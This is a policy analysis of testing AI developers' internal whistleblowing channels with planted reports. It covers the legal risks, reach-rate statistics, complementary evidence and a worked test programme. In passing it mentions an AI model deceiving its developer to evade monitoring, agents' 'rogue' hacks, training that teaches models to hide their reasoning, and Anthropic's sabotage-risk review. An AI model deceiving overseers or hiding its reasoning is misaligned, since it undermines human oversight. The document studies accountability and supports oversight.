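The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers people who learned of a breach through their work, including the self-employed and contractors' staff (Article 4). Article 6 protects them only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true. Article 23 obliges every member state to penalise people who knowingly report false information and to provide for compensation. *Whistleblower retaliation penalties under the EU Directive*, a guide from the compliance vendor WeMoral, notes that this gives the falsely accused a way to recover damages. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches of that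 act, so the Directive could cover a planted report at a developer's office in Paris or Dublin.

Article 23 contains no exception for research. A tester with the company's permission has a good argument that a planted report isn't false in the sense the Directive intends, because the company commissioned it. But each country sets its own penalties, so a developer should get local legal advice before planting cases in Europe.

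An employee who ran an unauthorised test in California might still have some protection for reporting what it revealed. If the employee discovered that the company had no anonymous process and told the Attorney General, that disclosure would be true, and section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The company could still try to dismiss the employee for the invented report. Once the employee had shown that the true disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and the deliberately false report could provide that evidence.

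### Recordings, computers and personal data

Testers who call a telephone hotline may want to record the call so that they have an accurate account of it. California Penal Code section 632 makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. In the 2015 text of the section, reproduced by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, a first offence carried a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment or both.

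The Los Angeles police secretly filmed the officers they tested but, on the city attorney's advice, did not record sound, a choice the inspector general questioned. Section 632 does not cover conversations that the people involved could reasonably expect someone to overhear, and the undercover officers were talking to colleagues at front desks and on public streets.

That argument would not help much with an ethics hotline, where the company has usually promised the caller confidentiality. Calling from California to a call centre in another state might not help either. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's rule to a firm that had recorded calls with Californians from its office in Georgia. The company could announce that it records all calls, but this would frighten off real callers who want to stay anonymous. It is simpler not to record,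 and to have testers make notes immediately after the call.

Computer-crime law matters most to an employee who wants to find out what happened to a planted case. Submitting the case through the company's web form is ordinary use, but borrowing a compliance officer's login to see who opened it is probably a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database, and the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. An employee who opens a case file that their job allows them to open would therefore probably not break the federal law, whatever their motive. California Penal Code section 502 is broader and can cover people who have permission to open data but copy or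 use it without permission. An authorised test should list the systems and files that each tester may use.

Records of how long a named compliance officer held a report are personal data. The GDPR normally requires researchers to tell people when they collect such data. Article 14 makes an exception if telling them would seriously impair the research, provided that the researchers protect the people concerned. This exception could cover case files that the company hands over. Article 13, which covers data collected directly from the person, has no equivalent exception, so it is legally harder to justify collecting an e-mail that the officer sends to a tester without telling the officer than to justify using the company's own record of the same exchange. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk to staff, but the data remain personal as long as someone holds the key linking codes to names.

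### Keeping a planted case out of official reports

Permission to run the test does least to reduce the risk that honest staff will believe the planted case and report it to the state. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

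The law defines such an incident narrowly. For three of the four kinds, someone or something must already have come to harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

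According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the definition is too narrow to cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The engineer's report would normally fall outside it too, because a filter can be off for three weeks without anyone getting hurt. That would change if the testers dramatized the report by adding that a customer had used the model's answers to poison people. A planted report that a model had been hiding its actions from the monitoring team could qualify even if no one was injured.

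SB 53 also bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A compliance officer who did not know the case was planted would seem to qualify for this exception. The company is in a weaker position, because its custodians knew the case was planted while the compliance officer was filing the report. SB 53 does not address whether their knowledge counts as the company's.

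A developer may amend an incident report when it learns more, but by then officials could have spent days on an invented emergency. A custodian should therefore see every draft report to an authority before it leaves the company. If a draft is based on the planted case, the custodian should withdraw the case by telling the people handling it that it was invented. Researchers can still count the case as having reached whoever was about to sign the report. A fifteen-day reporting deadline leaves time for this, but a 24-hour deadline may not, particularly at a weekend, so testers should not plant cases that involve an imminent risk of death.

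Besides incident reports, large developers send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A planted case that is still open when someone writes the summary could end up in it. Directors can receive a planted case as part of the test, but they need to know it was planted before they rely on it in a public statement or a decision about a release.

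A colleague who saw a convincing planted report and thought the company was concealing a real incident might also go to the Attorney General. The colleague would have reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, so the company could not legally punish them even though the incident never happened. The company would also have to explain the test to the Attorney General.

A planted case that alleges a crime can also start a deadline for reporting to prosecutors. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a US Justice Department programme under which a company can earn a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it. To qualify, the company has to report the matter within 120 days of receiving an internal complaint, among other conditions. Reporting is voluntary, but a company that believed a planted accusation of fraud would have a strong incentive to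 report it. Penman similarly argued that the Singapore e-mails could have led companies already under a settlement to report a hoax to their regulators.

These deadlines could affect more planted cases in future. California's governor has recommended expanding incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

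### Why housing testers can sue

American housing testers have a stronger legal position because of the US Supreme Court's judgment in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, asked a company near Richmond, Virginia, about apartments on behalf of a fair-housing group, with no intention of renting. According to their complaint, the company repeatedly told Coleman it had nothing available but told Willis it had vacancies.

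The Court held that Coleman could sue over the lie, even though she had gone there expecting to hear it. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. Congress had therefore given everyone a right to truthful information about housing, and the lie was an injury in itself, whatever Coleman's reasons for asking. Willis had received a truthful answer, so he could not sue on the same ground.

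No comparable law gives "any person" a right to a proper answer from an AI developer's hotline. SB 53 requires developers to run an internal reporting process for covered employees who believe what they are reporting. A developer that ignored a planted report would not have broken that duty to the tester, although its silence would be good evidence that it might ignore a real report too.

*Havens* is also a decision about who may sue. The Court did not rule that testers may mislead people, and the judgment would be no defence if a developer sued a tester for misrepresentation or breach of contract. Even the right to sue remains uncertain outside housing. In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), the Court could have decided whether a woman who checked hotel websites for disability information, without planning to stay, could sue over what was missing, but it dismissed the case as moot.

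### Whether a regulator could test in secret

SB 53 gives no state body the power to test a developer covertly. The Attorney General receives reports from employees and can sue for civil penalties, while the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

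The Attorney General has general powers of investigation under sections 11180 and 11181 of California's Government Code, which allow the heads of state departments to inspect records and issue subpoenas on matters within their jurisdiction. The Attorney General could use these powers to follow a real report through a developer's files, which would show every stage that a tester cannot see. The sections neither authorise nor forbid invented reports. In practice, an investigator who wanted to pose as a member of a developer's safety team would probably need help from someone inside.

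Soltes suggests that the FBI could call a company's hotline before prosecutors decide whether to charge the company. The call would detect a disconnected line with little effort, but it would not show whether directors hear about serious reports.

In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents and access to a model to evaluate it. Each demand must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, so the developer knows about it from the start.

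The closest existing power to covert testing is in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which allows authorities to obtain product samples "under a cover identity". Article 75 of the AI Act gives the AI Office the same powers over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. An official could presumably subscribe to a chatbot under a false name to see how it behaves. But a reporting channel is not a product, and neither law mentions planting a report in one.

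Legislators could help a regulator avoid the problem by requiring developers to run blind tests themselves and give the regulator the results. The Los Angeles police tests began in much the same way.

### Testing without permission

Courts have sometimes been lenient with people who lied to get inside a company. In the 1990s, two ABC television producers used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how it handled meat. A jury found ABC liable for fraud, but in *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), a federal appeals court threw out that verdict because Food Lion had not shown that it lost money by relying on the lies. The court upheld the findings that the producers had trespassed and been disloyal to their employer, for which Food Lion received two dollars in damages.

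An AI developer could find it easier to prove a loss. If six engineers spent three days looking for a fault that did not exist, the company could calculate the cost from their salaries. An employee who had invented the fault would also have deceived their employer, and would probably lose their job long before a court considered damages.

Sharing the results outside the company adds a further risk. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a qualifying concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague able to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include university researchers or journalists, so an employee who showed them the company's internal replies could breach a confidentiality agreement even if the replies were real.

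In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Anthropic has removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and, as AIWI reports, said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns. That promise covers criticism of the company, but it does not clearly extend to sharing documents from an unauthorised test.

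Outsiders may hear from a developer's lawyers even if they deceive nobody. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign urging companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began. Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it, and the article does not quote the letter or describe its legal argument. He said AIWI was comfortable with its legal position, but researchers who had sent the same company an invented emergency would have much less reason to feel comfortable with theirs.

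## What a set of planted cases can and cannot prove

A developer that agrees to a test will probably want to limit how many planted cases its staff have to handle, which also limits what anyone can conclude from the results. Twenty cases are enough to expose a channel that loses half its reports, but too few to show that a channel is reliable.

### How small losses add up

A planted case reaches a decision-maker only if it passes every stage, so the reach rate is a product:

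reach rate = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the share of cases that pass intake. Each later p is the share that pass a given stage, out of the cases that passed the stage before. Suppose 95% of cases pass intake, 90% of those pass triage, 80% of those pass expert review, and 70% of those reach a decision-maker in time. The reach rate is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 48%.

Staff at each stage could truthfully say that they pass on most of the concerns they receive, yet more than half of all concerns never arrive. By the same formula, improving the last stage from 70% to 90% would help more than perfecting intake, raising the reach rate to 62% rather than 50%.

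Researchers can't find the share of cases that pass every stage by testing each stage with a fresh batch and multiplying the pass rates. Suppose half the cases are easy to understand and always pass both triage and expert review, while the other half are hard and pass each stage half the time. Triage would pass 75% of all cases, and so would experts given a fresh batch. Multiplying those rates suggests that about 56% of cases pass both stages, but the true figure is 62.5%, because triage removes many of the hard cases before the experts see them. If a custodian rescues a case lost at intake so that researchers can observe the later stages, the researchers should leave that case out of this calculation.

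The later stages are also harder to measure. In the first example, only about 14 of 20 planted cases would reach the last stage, so the 70% would be a much rougher estimate than the 95%.

### What ten or twenty cases can show

Suppose a developer agrees to 20 planted cases and all of them reach a decision-maker. If the channel's true failure rate is f, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − f)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 14%, so a higher failure rate is unlikely, but the channel could still lose as many as one serious concern in seven. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of cases, gives nearly the same figure, 15%.

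| Planted cases, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Bad results are more informative than good ones. One of GAO's ten complaints to the Labor Department succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 45%. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but even the top of it is far below the 93% success rate the division had reported.

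A small test is therefore better at disproving a strong promise than at measuring a rate. AI developers say that serious concerns will reach senior leaders, but they don't say how often. If it is fair to read that promise as 95% of the time, researchers could plant ten cases and agree beforehand that three or more failures would count against the company. The table shows the chance of three or more failures for channels of different reliability.

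| True reach rate | Chance of three or more failures in ten |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 48% | 96% |

This rule would rarely fail a good channel and would usually fail a bad one, but a mediocre channel, with a reach rate of 80%, would pass about two times in three. Researchers and the company need to agree on the rule before the first case goes out, because after a third failure the company can easily find a reason not to count one of the three.

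### Why comparisons need many more cases

It takes far more cases to show that a channel treats two kinds of report differently. For reach rates p and q, with an average of m, the usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a reach rate of 80% from one of 60% requires an n of 82 per group, or 164 cases in total. An experiment with 24 reports, 12 of them anonymous, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were about as large as that between 95% for named reports and 40% for anonymous ones.

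The economists Kline, Rose and Walters faced this problem when they wanted to judge individual employers. They sent roughly 84,000 invented job applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which uses the results to grade individual firms, describes five waves that each aimed for 25 jobs per company, with up to eight applications per job. That would have meant as many as 1,000 applications per company, but closed vacancies and the pandemic reduced the total.

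Even 1,000 applications give an imprecise result. If a company calls back about 8 percent of applicants, as employers did in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, and half the applications carry each type of name, the margin of error on the difference in callback rates is about 3.4 percentage points either way. That is larger than the 3.2-point gap found in the experiment.

*Audits as Evidence* (2019) tries to detect discrimination by individual employers from only four or eight applications per job. It can do this because it also uses the pattern across all the jobs in an experiment (2,305 in one case). There are too few leading AI developers to provide such a pattern, so researchers would have to judge each company almost entirely on its own results.

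The main question about a reporting channel is easier to answer. Researchers studying discrimination look for a gap of a few points between two low callback rates, while a developer's promise implies a reach rate close to 100%. If half the planted cases disappear, testers can detect the problem with fewer than 1,000 cases.

All these calculations assume that each case is a separate trial. At a large employer, applications go to managers in many places, but at an AI developer the same few people might handle every planted case. When each person handles k cases, statisticians divide the total number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)r, where r measures how similar one person's results tend to be. With 40 cases, four compliance officers and an r of 0.2, the test gives only about as much information as 14 independent cases. If those four are the whole team, the results still describe how that team performs,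 but they are a weaker guide to how it will perform after one of the officers leaves.

### How few real reports there may be

Planted cases are easier to hide among many real ones, but AI developers have disclosed almost nothing about how many reports they receive. One of the few figures comes from a 2025 paper by the evaluation organisation METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or to the measures against them.

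That answer covers one subject and one kind of breach, so Anthropic may have received reports about other things. Staff could also have raised worries about sabotage through the company's forum for safety suggestions.

The same review describes a problem that came to light in another way. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The problem may not have breached any policy, and perhaps nobody had noticed it. But Anthropic had received no such reports about this safety document, and corrected it only after an outsider asked. METR also recommended that Anthropic work harder to gather and document incidents,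 so that a statement about finding none would be more convincing.

Specialised reports appear to be rare even at large companies in other industries. Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million hotline reports, of which 54.9% concerned human-resources matters such as harassment and only 0.7% concerned accounting and finance. Companies averaged fewer than 14 accounting reports each over all the years in the data. AI safety concerns could be just as rare at a developer whose hotline also takes complaints about managers and expenses.

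This makes large tests very slow. Houston's 5 percent aim would allow a developer with 40 serious reports a year to plant two cases a year. At that rate, twenty cases would take ten years, and the comparison that needs 164 cases would take 82 years.

A developer could plant more cases at once and accept that staff will be more likely to notice. Compliance staff who read every hotline complaint might not see the increase, but the experts who receive only the safety reports probably would.

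Several developers could instead pool their results. If five companies each accepted 12 cases, the 60 together would measure an average reach rate of 70% to within about 12 points either way. That average would be useful to legislators but much less useful to an employee, because one company could have a reach rate of 95% and another 30%.

### Reports that nobody sends

Planted cases test only what happens after someone sends a report, and many real concerns are never reported. In the earlier example of a developer whose staff come across 40 serious problems but report only two, a reach rate of 48% means about one of the 40 reaches a decision-maker. A perfect channel would deliver both reports. Doubling the number of people willing to report would also get about two problems to a decision-maker, but planted cases could not show whether the developer had achieved this.

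The company could do as much good by doubling the number of people willing to report, but planted cases would not show whether it had succeeded.

Employees' willingness to report concerns depends partly on what happens to their colleagues. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion article, describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers days after its president signed an accord that promised cooperation with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which they dispute. One of them, Jasmine Wang, says she opened an executive's e-mail by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch campaigns for whistleblowers, and OpenAI may have had good grounds that it has not made public. Colleagues cannot check either account, as was also the case after the dismissal of a safety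 executive in January, and some may keep quiet about their concerns even if every planted case that month reaches the board.

AIWI's interviews are the best available evidence on this silence. The group spoke to about 170 governance researchers and some insiders before it began offering support to whistleblowers, and it has also surveyed staff at leading developers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode, the host Nathan Labenz gives the main findings:

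- most insiders did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy
- about half were not confident that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern
- none were confident that regulators would understand their concerns and act on them

One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out if someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, some staff may avoid learning how the channel works.

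Labenz does not say how many people answered the survey, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. The interviews were not all negative, however. In *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI says it had an "okay" impression of at least one company's system, but that neither insiders nor AIWI know how well the systems work.

### Real concerns are less tidy than planted ones

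The finding that half of insiders doubt their own judgement suggests that many real reports will be tentative. Planted cases will be clearer, because independent experts have to agree beforehand that they are serious. A real engineer might write that the virus filter's logs look odd, that a colleague thinks it is only a display error, and that they are sorry to bother anyone. Triage staff will find that message easier to close than a planted case. A high reach rate for clear cases is therefore little evidence of a high rate for doubtful ones, though a low rate suggests a problem with both.

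Many concerns also never take the form of a report. OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions, so a warning may begin as a remark in a meeting and continue in a chat thread. AIWI recounts that Jack Poulson, a Google researcher, spent about a month seeking clarification inside the company about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. A planted case sent as a single e-mail cannot reproduce a month of questions and partial answers. An employee could raise an invented problem in a meeting as a test, but would have to mislead close colleagues face to face and might struggle to regain their trust.

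Staff who recognise a planted case may also handle it better than usual. Houston's analysts reported spotting 6% of theirs, but a developer's engineers could spot more. Suppose 16 of 20 planted cases reach a decision-maker, and staff later say they suspected four of those 16. Excluding those four leaves 12 of 16, so the rate falls from 80% to 75%. Researchers should publish both figures. Neither measures how much extra care staff took with every report because they knew a test was coming.

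### When a concern arrives and nothing changes

The reach rate measures how often planted concerns reach decision-makers, not what they do next. Decision-makers may reject a concern for good reasons, for example because another safeguard already covers the danger or a fix would create a worse one. A test that counted a case as a success only if the company changed course would score these decisions as failures.

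Raising a concern can also end badly for the person who does it, even if the concern reaches the right people. Labenz, an outside tester of GPT-4 before its release, thought OpenAI's testing project was too small and its early safety measures ineffective, and he eventually took his concerns to the board. His warning would count as a success in a reach rate, even though, by his account, OpenAI then dismissed him from the project for going to the board.

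Planted cases are especially poor at testing the final decision, because the danger is not real. An executive who checks the virus filter and finds it running should do nothing. To learn whether the same executive would delay a profitable release to repair a real fault, researchers have to follow real concerns.

### What other evidence adds

The table compares planted cases with other ways of judging a reporting channel.

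| Evidence | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Reports that disappear, because researchers know what they sent | Staff who stay silent, and the quality of the final decision |
| Tracing real reports | Genuine disputes and how the company settled them | Reports that nobody recorded |
| Random sample of closed files | How staff handle typical recorded cases | Reports that nobody recorded, and conversations outside the file |
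| Anonymous staff survey | Awareness, fear and concerns that people kept to themselves | Staff who do not answer |
| Interviews with insiders | Why people do or do not speak | How common each reason is |
| Hotline data from many companies | Whether use of a hotline goes with fewer problems later | The text of the reports, and proof of cause |
| Published whistleblower cases | The whole course of a concern and what it cost the person | Concerns that companies settled quietly |

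Published cases give the most detail about what follows a report. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six of them about named people. All six had tried internal channels before going outside the company. This does not mean that internal channels always fail, because if a company had fixed the problem after the first e-mail, nobody would have had a reason to publish the story.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, cover a longer period, from 1978 to 2020, and 15 industries. They recorded dozens of features of each case to help governments design a whistleblower programme for AI. Their findings suggest that these programmes work better when they pay and protect whistleblowers. This helps in understanding motives, but their cases also come from people who did speak up.

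Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) need the same caution. AIWI reports that 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, and that people who did so account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. The second figure is partly unavoidable, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it has not heard about, so it is a weaker argument against using internal channels than it seems. Both figures also leave out everyone whose employer solved the problem and who never went to the SEC.

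Stubben and Welch's data include cases that published stories leave out. They found that companies with more reports had fewer fines and lawsuits, even after controlling for other differences between companies. But companies that promote their hotlines may also be better run in ways the data do not capture. The share of reports about accounting fell after a 2010 law offered rewards to people who took such matters to the government. A developer's report count could similarly fall because staff have found a better place to report.

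The survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University can reach people who have never reported anything. It includes trivial questions that only someone inside the industry could answer, so it can identify impostors without collecting names. Respondents need not say where they work, and AIWI has promised not to rank companies. This should make people more willing to answer, but the survey will not show which developer's staff are most afraid. A developer could find out how afraid its own staff are by letting an outside body ask them the same questions.

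METR tried another way of checking a company's account. It got permission to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to METR's questions about the model. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. The questions were not about reporting channels, but the same method would work well for checking them. An interviewer could ask engineers where they would send a serious concern and compare their replies with the official procedure.

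Tracing real reports is more useful when researchers also plant cases. GAO found gaps in the Labor Department's files by planting complaints, and with enough planted cases researchers can also estimate how many real reports are missing. Suppose a developer's system contains 40 real safety reports from the past year, and staff recorded 16 of 20 planted ones. If real reports go missing at the same rate, employees sent about 40 / 0.8 = 50, and about ten are missing. With only 20 planted cases, the recording rate could be between 56% and 94%, so employees could have sent anywhere from 42 to 71 reports. Real reports that begin as a remark in a meeting probably go missing more often than planted ones sent through a form, so the higher end of that range is more likely.

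## A worked test programme for one AI developer

The developer, staff and results in this example are invented. The developer receives about 40 serious safety reports a year. Its board hires an outside auditor to plant three cases over twelve months. Three cases are too few to calculate a reach rate but may be enough to expose a badly broken step. The board's written authorisation exempts the testers from the company's ban on knowingly false reports.

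The company tells all its staff that a few reports in the coming year will be invented, but not when they will arrive. It also promises not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake in a test.

Two custodians hold the list of planted cases. One is a company lawyer who sees every draft notice to a regulator. The other runs the system that carries out decisions about releasing models and giving staff access to them, so she can intercept an order before it takes effect. Neither handles safety reports or grades the test. The auditor's team knows the cases because it wrote them, but the directors and executives who might receive them do not.

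### Three harmless cases

| | Missing evaluation | Early internal use | Ignored test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | The release file for a translation model lacks a required safety evaluation | Staff are using a model that nobody has reviewed | A monitor missed 14 of 50 requests for malware, and nobody replied to the person who found this |
| Entry point | An engineer's e-mail to the safety team | Anonymous web form | A contractor's e-mail to her contact at the developer |
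| Supporting record | The incomplete release file | An access log, and a review register with no entry for the model | A results sheet in a shared folder |
| Correct response | Look for the evaluation, and hold the release until someone finds or runs it | Confirm the use, look for a review and tell the board | Repeat the test and decide whether the monitor needs repair |
| Deadline | 5 working days | 10 working days | 10 working days |
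| Decision-maker | The executive who approves the release | The chair of the board's safety committee | The executive in charge of safeguards |
| Stopping point | Before an order to hold or release the model takes effect | Before anyone loses access to the model | Before anyone changes the live monitor |

The custodians also stop any case before someone disciplines an employee, complains to the contractor's employer or notifies an outside body.

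Each case needs a record that passes an obvious check but can't do damage. Here, the company has already cancelled the translation model, so it loses nothing if the executive holds the release. Only the product lead and the release custodian know about the cancellation, and the custodian has temporarily removed the model's evaluation from the file.

For the early-use case, the custodian takes an old model that the company reviewed a year ago and gives it a new internal name. Three test accounts then send it harmless questions. Anyone who opens the access log will find real traffic to a model with no review on record. A thorough investigator might work out that it is the old model. Closing the report would then be correct, and the auditor would score it as correct.

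The contractor is a volunteer, and her employer has agreed to the test. She did run the malware test, but on a version of the monitor that the developer has since retired. She blames nobody in her e-mail, because she sent the original result to a shared mailbox that the custodian controls.

At some companies, the decision-maker may be the hardest entry to fill in. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. An auditor there would have to find this out before planting any cases. If nobody at the company could say, the auditor should publish that.

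### Ten working days

The early-use case begins on a Monday, when a tester fills in the web form. The message says that people on a research team have been using a model called K-7 since Thursday and that the sender can't find a safety review for it. The hotline issues a case number, and a compliance officer opens the report that afternoon.

On day 2 the officer asks through the hotline how the sender knows. The tester replies, as prepared, that they saw the name in an access log and would rather not say more. Unlike Soltes, an authorised tester can answer such questions, so the case can continue.

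On day 3 the officer labels the report an AI safety concern and sends it to two technical reviewers. One of them finds 212 requests to K-7 in the log and no entry in the review register. On day 4 he tells the officer in a chat message that he has found no review and that the requests are continuing.

On day 5 the officer adds a line to the safety executive's weekly digest: "K-7 is missing from the review register. Probably a naming error." Her guess is nearly right, but nobody has checked it.

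The executive reads the digest on day 8 and asks the reviewer whether it is a naming error. He says that he doesn't know and that people are still using the model. On day 9 she sends the chair of the board's safety committee a full account.

On day 10 the chair orders the company to suspend access to K-7 until someone has reviewed it. He writes that nobody can yet say what the model can do, and that a pause would affect only three accounts. The order goes to the release custodian, who stops it and tells the chair and the executive that the case was planted. By then the case has taken 11 hours of staff time.

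### The scoring sheet

The auditor gives the board the blank scoring sheet before planting the first case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the questions and the success criteria in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

| | Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Did the whole message enter the system? | Hotline record, compared with the tester's copy | Pass, day 1 |
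| Accurate summary | Did each new version keep the essential facts? | E-mails, chat messages and digests | 2 of 4 facts on day 5; all 4 on day 9 |
| Arrival | Did the decision-maker receive a recognisable version in time? | The chair's messages | Pass, day 9 |
| Reasoned decision | Did the decision-maker have enough information, decide and give reasons? | The chair's order | Pass, day 10 |

The four essential facts are which model it is, that staff are using it, that it has no review on record and that the use is continuing. The officer's digest entry left out both facts about use. This case would count as a success in a reach rate, but it reached the chair only because the executive asked a question instead of accepting the officer's guess.

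The question about the decision is close to the standard in OpenAI's policy, which is whether the right people are making or have made a decision "based on sufficient information". The chair would also have passed if he had let the use continue and explained why that was safe, but not if he had only written "noted".

Two graders independently score each case from copies with names removed. If the custodians withdraw a case early, the graders score the steps already completed and mark the rest as "withdrawn" rather than as failures.

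### When a real report arrives at the same time

Suppose that on day 4 another employee reports that a security alert has stopped working. Every morning the custodians receive a list of open safety reports, showing how long each has waited and who is handling it. If the new report needs someone who is busy with the planted case, K-7, the custodians withdraw K-7 immediately. Here the reviewers have time for both, so the test continues.

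A real report that another model is in use without a review would be more dangerous, because staff could confuse it with K-7 and might drop both when they learned that K-7 was a test. If such a report arrives, the custodians should withdraw K-7 straight away and tell the people handling it that every other open report is real. They can say this only if the auditor never has two planted cases open at once, so the programme needs that rule from the start.

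An employee might also notice K-7 in the access log and report it independently. That employee is acting in good faith, even though a custodian created the problem, and should get the same protection as anyone else who reports a concern. The custodians should thank them and explain the test when it ends.

### Debriefing and cleaning up the records

Within one working day of the case ending, the auditor talks to everyone who handled it. The auditor asks the officer and the reviewers whether anything about the report seemed odd before revealing that it was planted, because people who already know may think they suspected it all along. The auditor tells the officer about her digest entry in private. If the case had stalled with her, the auditor would have waited until the deadline before telling anyone.

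The custodians then look for every copy of the report, including those in the hotline system, the chat thread, the digest and the chair's messages. They move the originals to a sealed test file and leave a note in each place saying that the case was planted. This takes more work than deleting everything, but it lets people check the grades afterwards.

They also remove the planted case from the company's statistics so that it doesn't mislead directors who rely on them. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board, for example, cover even unsubstantiated reports.

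Finally, the release custodian closes the three test accounts and restores the old model's original name. The lawyer searches again for leftover copies before the company sends its next summary to the state.

### What to publish

The board and the auditor agree on the contents of the public report before the first case goes out. It should include:

- the number of cases planted and withdrawn, and how many passed each line of the scoring sheet
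- the deadlines, and the position of each decision-maker
- how many of the people handling the cases suspected a test, and how much staff time the cases took
- what the company has changed as a result

The report leaves out names and any wording the auditor wants to reuse. It gives counts rather than percentages, because "67% of cases arrived" sounds much more precise than "two out of three".

The company may correct factual errors and ask the auditor to remove trade secrets, but the contract must deny it the right to approve the conclusions. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, a summary of an October 2026 Reuters report, says that both companies tried to restrict what independent evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

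Some redactions are reasonable, and an auditor can tell readers whether they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### Who could run it

A developer could give the work to an internal audit department, which checks the rest of the company and reports to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three ways to staff one:

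- Employees know the company well and can handle secret material safely, but outsiders may feel that the company is marking its own work.
- An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about how the company really operates, and the company has to share more sensitive information.
- A mixed team has an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. It needs more coordination, but the paper finds that it offers the best balance.

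A company can also change its arrangement over time. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the British bank Monzo, which moved from a fully outsourced audit team to a largely internal one between 2018 and 2024.

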